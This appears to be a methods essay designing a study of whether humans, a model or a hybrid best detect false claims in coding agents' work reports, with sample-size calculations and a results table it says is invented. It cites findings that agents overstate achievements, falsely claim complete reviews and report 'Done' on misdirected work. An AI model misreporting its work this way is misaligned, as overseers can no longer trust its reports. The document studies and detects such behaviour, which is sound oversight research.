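Yang, He and colleagues (*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, 2026) found a false or unsupported claim in 37% of 435 coding agents' reports sampled from real sessions. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, 2026) had agents review sets of files containing planted defects. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects, compared with 32% for agents that had seen at least part of every file.

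Yang and colleagues built a false-claim detector on GPT-6 Astra, and their figures imply that it flagged 87% of the false claims and 2.2% of the true ones. When given a one-sentence request instead, the same model flagged 60% of the false claims and 4.2% of the true ones. They did not test human judges, so the company can't tell from their study which judges to use.

Each judge decides whether a report makes any claim about the agent's work that the record contradicts or fails to support. To score a hit, the judge must also identify a claim that is actually false, so correctly guessing that the report contains one isn't enough. This is a different question from whether the agent succeeded. One agent in Yang and colleagues' study passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but had sent its work to the wrong place. In *EVIDENT* (2026), which examined agents that operate apps and websites, people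 and model judges rarely disagreed about whether a task had succeeded but disagreed more often about the evidence for it.

The human judges are 24 developers of the kind the company would hire. None of them is on the research team or helps write the reference labels. The model judge is one named version with one fixed prompt. The hybrid keeps the model's verdict when the model's confidence is high and sends the other reports to a developer. The researchers can calculate the hybrid's score from verdicts they already have, although developers might behave differently if they saw only difficult reports.

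Every judge gets the report, the complete record of the agent's actions and a tool for searching it. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) likewise gave human annotators exactly the information its model judge had, without showing them the model's verdicts. Developers have 20 minutes per report, cannot use AI assistance and receive a bonus for accuracy. Three developers judge each report separately and the model judges it three times, which gives individual and panel scores for both. This equalises information and the number of votes but not cost, which the study reports separately.

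### Labels, cases and thresholds

Two senior engineers label each report independently. Each has an hour and a saved copy of the agent's workspace in which to rerun its commands. A third engineer settles disagreements. Nobody who writes labels sees a judge's verdict.

One annotator per report would not be enough. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), pairs of annotators agreed 88.4% of the time on whether an agent had succeeded. If the annotators were equally accurate and erred independently, each was wrong about 6% of the time, twice the difference this study is designed to detect. Labels from existing benchmarks need checking too. Ying, Collins and colleagues asked people questions from nine benchmarks for *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* (2025). On average, people agreed with the official answers only 69.7% of the time, though many of the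 questions were about morals or humour, where there may be no single right answer.

The engineers and all the judges need the same written rules on how strict to be. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent said that an installation command had created a certain file. Their detector flagged the claim because the agent had never checked that the file existed. The claim was acceptable under the human label because the command normally creates that file. Some claims will still be impossible to label because the evidence is missing or inconclusive, as in Yang and colleagues' sample. The study should publish how many reports are affected and how each judge voted on them, because leaving them out makes the test easier.

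The test cases are a random sample of the current agent's reports, of which about 37% are false. There is no need to balance the set artificially, since that would mean discarding true reports that the engineers had already labelled. But suppose the company expects a new version of the agent to make false claims in only 10% of its reports. The researchers then reweight the results to that base rate, *b*:

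accuracy = *b* × hit rate + (1 − *b*) × (1 − false-alarm rate)

This assumes the new agent's false claims are as hard to spot as the old one's. The company should check this on a small sample as soon as the new agent is running.

The design uses a separate random sample of 400 labelled reports to choose the prompt, threshold and routing rule, and to convert each judge's confidence into observed frequencies. A default threshold is not good enough. In *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), at a threshold of 0.5, one small model accepted 88% of agents' successful runs, while the other judges accepted between 35% and 65%.

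Before anyone judges the test reports, the researchers register that the main comparison will be between one developer and one run of the model, on accuracy at a 10% base rate. For each report, they use the verdict of one of the three developers, picked at random. They will call the model better only if the whole 95% confidence interval for its lead is above zero. They also register that a missing verdict counts as a flag, because the company would send such a report to someone else.

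### How many reports and how many developers

The number of reports depends on how often the two judges disagree. Since the verdicts are yes or no, exactly one judge is right whenever they disagree. Suppose this happens on 12% of reports and the model is right three points more often overall. The model alone is then right on 7.5% of reports and the developer alone on 4.5%. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, the study needs

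*n* = [1.96 × √0.12 + 0.84 × √(0.12 − 0.03²)]² / 0.03² ≈ 1,040 reports.

The judges would disagree on about 125 of these, and the model would be right on about 78 of those 125. Several complications raise the number. Each row below makes one change to the basic calculation.

| Complication | Reports needed |
|---|---|
| None | 1,040 |
| Labels wrong on 6% of reports, independently of the judges | 1,350 |
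| Reweighting from 37% false reports to 10% | 1,370 |
| Judges disagree on 23% of reports | 2,040 |
| Result should hold for developers in general | 2,080, with 112 developers |

Reweighting makes the estimate less precise because the result then depends mostly on the true reports, and the false ones add little information. The judges would disagree on about 23% of reports if one were right 88% of the time, the other 85%, and their mistakes were unrelated. The 12% rate is therefore realistic only if the judges share many mistakes, which the researchers should check on the 400 set-up reports before fixing the sample size.

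The last row assumes that developers vary as much as the raters in the earlier example, with a standard deviation of eight points. Sampling 24 developers then adds a standard error of 1.6 points, however many reports they judge. The company can ignore this error if it only wants to know about the 24 people it would employ, but the error applies to any general claim that "models judge better than developers".

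The company's study needs 1,370 test reports. Three human verdicts per report, at 20 minutes per verdict, take 1,370 hours. Labelling these reports and the 400 set-up reports to create the answer key takes at least 3,540 hours, which is more than the human judging takes. This helps explain why so many studies use a few hundred cases and one set of labels.

### The table to publish

These results are invented. Developers cost $60 an hour, a model run costs 50 cents, and the hybrid sends a quarter of the reports to developers. The Brier scores are for a 10% base rate, where always answering "10%" would score 0.09.

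| Judge | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Accuracy, 37% false | Accuracy, 10% false | Brier score | Cost per report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One developer | 74% | 8% | 85.3% | 90.2% | 0.075 | $20.00 |
| Three developers, majority | 79% | 5% | 89.1% | 93.4% | 0.055 | $60.00 |
| Model, one run | 86% | 10% | 88.5% | 89.6% | 0.070 | $0.50 |
| Model, majority of three runs | 87% | 9% | 89.5% | 90.6% | 0.065 | $1.50 |
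| Hybrid, one developer | 86% | 7% | 90.4% | 92.3% | 0.060 | $5.50 |
| Hybrid, three developers | 88% | 6% | 91.8% | 93.4% | 0.050 | $15.50 |

On the test as it stands, the model beats a single developer by 3.2 points, which would be statistically significant. At the base rate the company expects, the model is 0.6 points behind, with a margin of error of about two points. Because the researchers registered the second comparison, they can't switch to the first after seeing the results.

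The company might still choose the model, which costs a fortieth as much as a developer. Per 1,000 reports at the 10% base rate, the model misses 12 fewer false reports than a developer but raises 18 more false alarms. The hybrid with one developer is more accurate than either the model or a developer alone, and each additional correct verdict it gives over the model alone costs about $185.

The published table should also have confidence intervals, with the range of scores among the 24 developers beside it. The individual verdicts belong in a data file, as Tedeschi and colleagues recommend, so that others can try a different voting rule or base rate.

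### Without a trustworthy answer key

Sometimes nobody can label the reports reliably, perhaps because the records are incomplete or the work is too difficult for the available engineers. If experts can offer only conflicting opinions, the Alternative Annotator Test can show whether a model is a typical annotator, but not whether its labels are correct.

Researchers can instead plant errors by changing one claim in a report, for example so that it says the agent ran a test that it skipped. They then know that this claim is false, but the unedited reports may also contain false claims. If 37% of them do, a perfect judge would flag that 37%, and the researchers would wrongly record each flag as a false alarm. They can therefore use planted errors to measure the hit rate, but they still need reports that somebody has checked to measure the false-alarm rate.

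Planted errors may also differ in kind from the errors agents make. Yang and colleagues sorted 339 claims that agents had later admitted were false or unsupported. About 69% overstated what the work had achieved, and only 3% misreported a number. A person planting errors in a hurry is likely to change numbers, which a judge can check against the log in seconds.

Smyth and colleagues' method for checking planted defects is a good way to validate planted errors. They confirmed that a model reported each defect when it saw only the relevant files, that it stopped reporting the defect once they removed it, and that every file they had listed as evidence was necessary. This removes ambiguous cases, but it could favour model judges because it also excludes any defect that the checking model cannot recognise. Having people validate half of the planted errors would show whether this matters.

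Some claims can be checked against a record, without planted examples or expert opinion. Smyth and colleagues compared agents' claims to have read every file with logs of what they had opened, and found that in 36% of runs the agent falsely claimed a complete review. This method works only when the relevant actions are recorded, and it can be lenient. A file counted as read if the agent saw one line unique to it, so some agents that passed had seen less than half of the text. The researchers also adjusted their tasks until agents reliably misreported, so 36% is a poor estimate of how often this happens in ordinary work.

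Another option is to wait and see whether the agent's claims hold up. If an agent reports that it has fixed a fault and the fault returns a week later, the report was probably false. Delayed outcomes come from real work, so they aren't artificial like planted errors. But some false claims never cause a visible problem, and some true reports are followed by a failure with another cause. Collecting enough outcomes may also take so long that the company has already replaced both the agent and the judge.

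As in the historic studies of mammograms, a judge's verdicts can also distort the outcomes, because nobody investigates the reports it passes. The company can correct for this by having engineers investigate a random 5% of the passed reports and counting each false one they find as 20. But if 1,000 passed reports contain 20 false ones, the engineers will find only one on average, and more than a third of the time they will find none.
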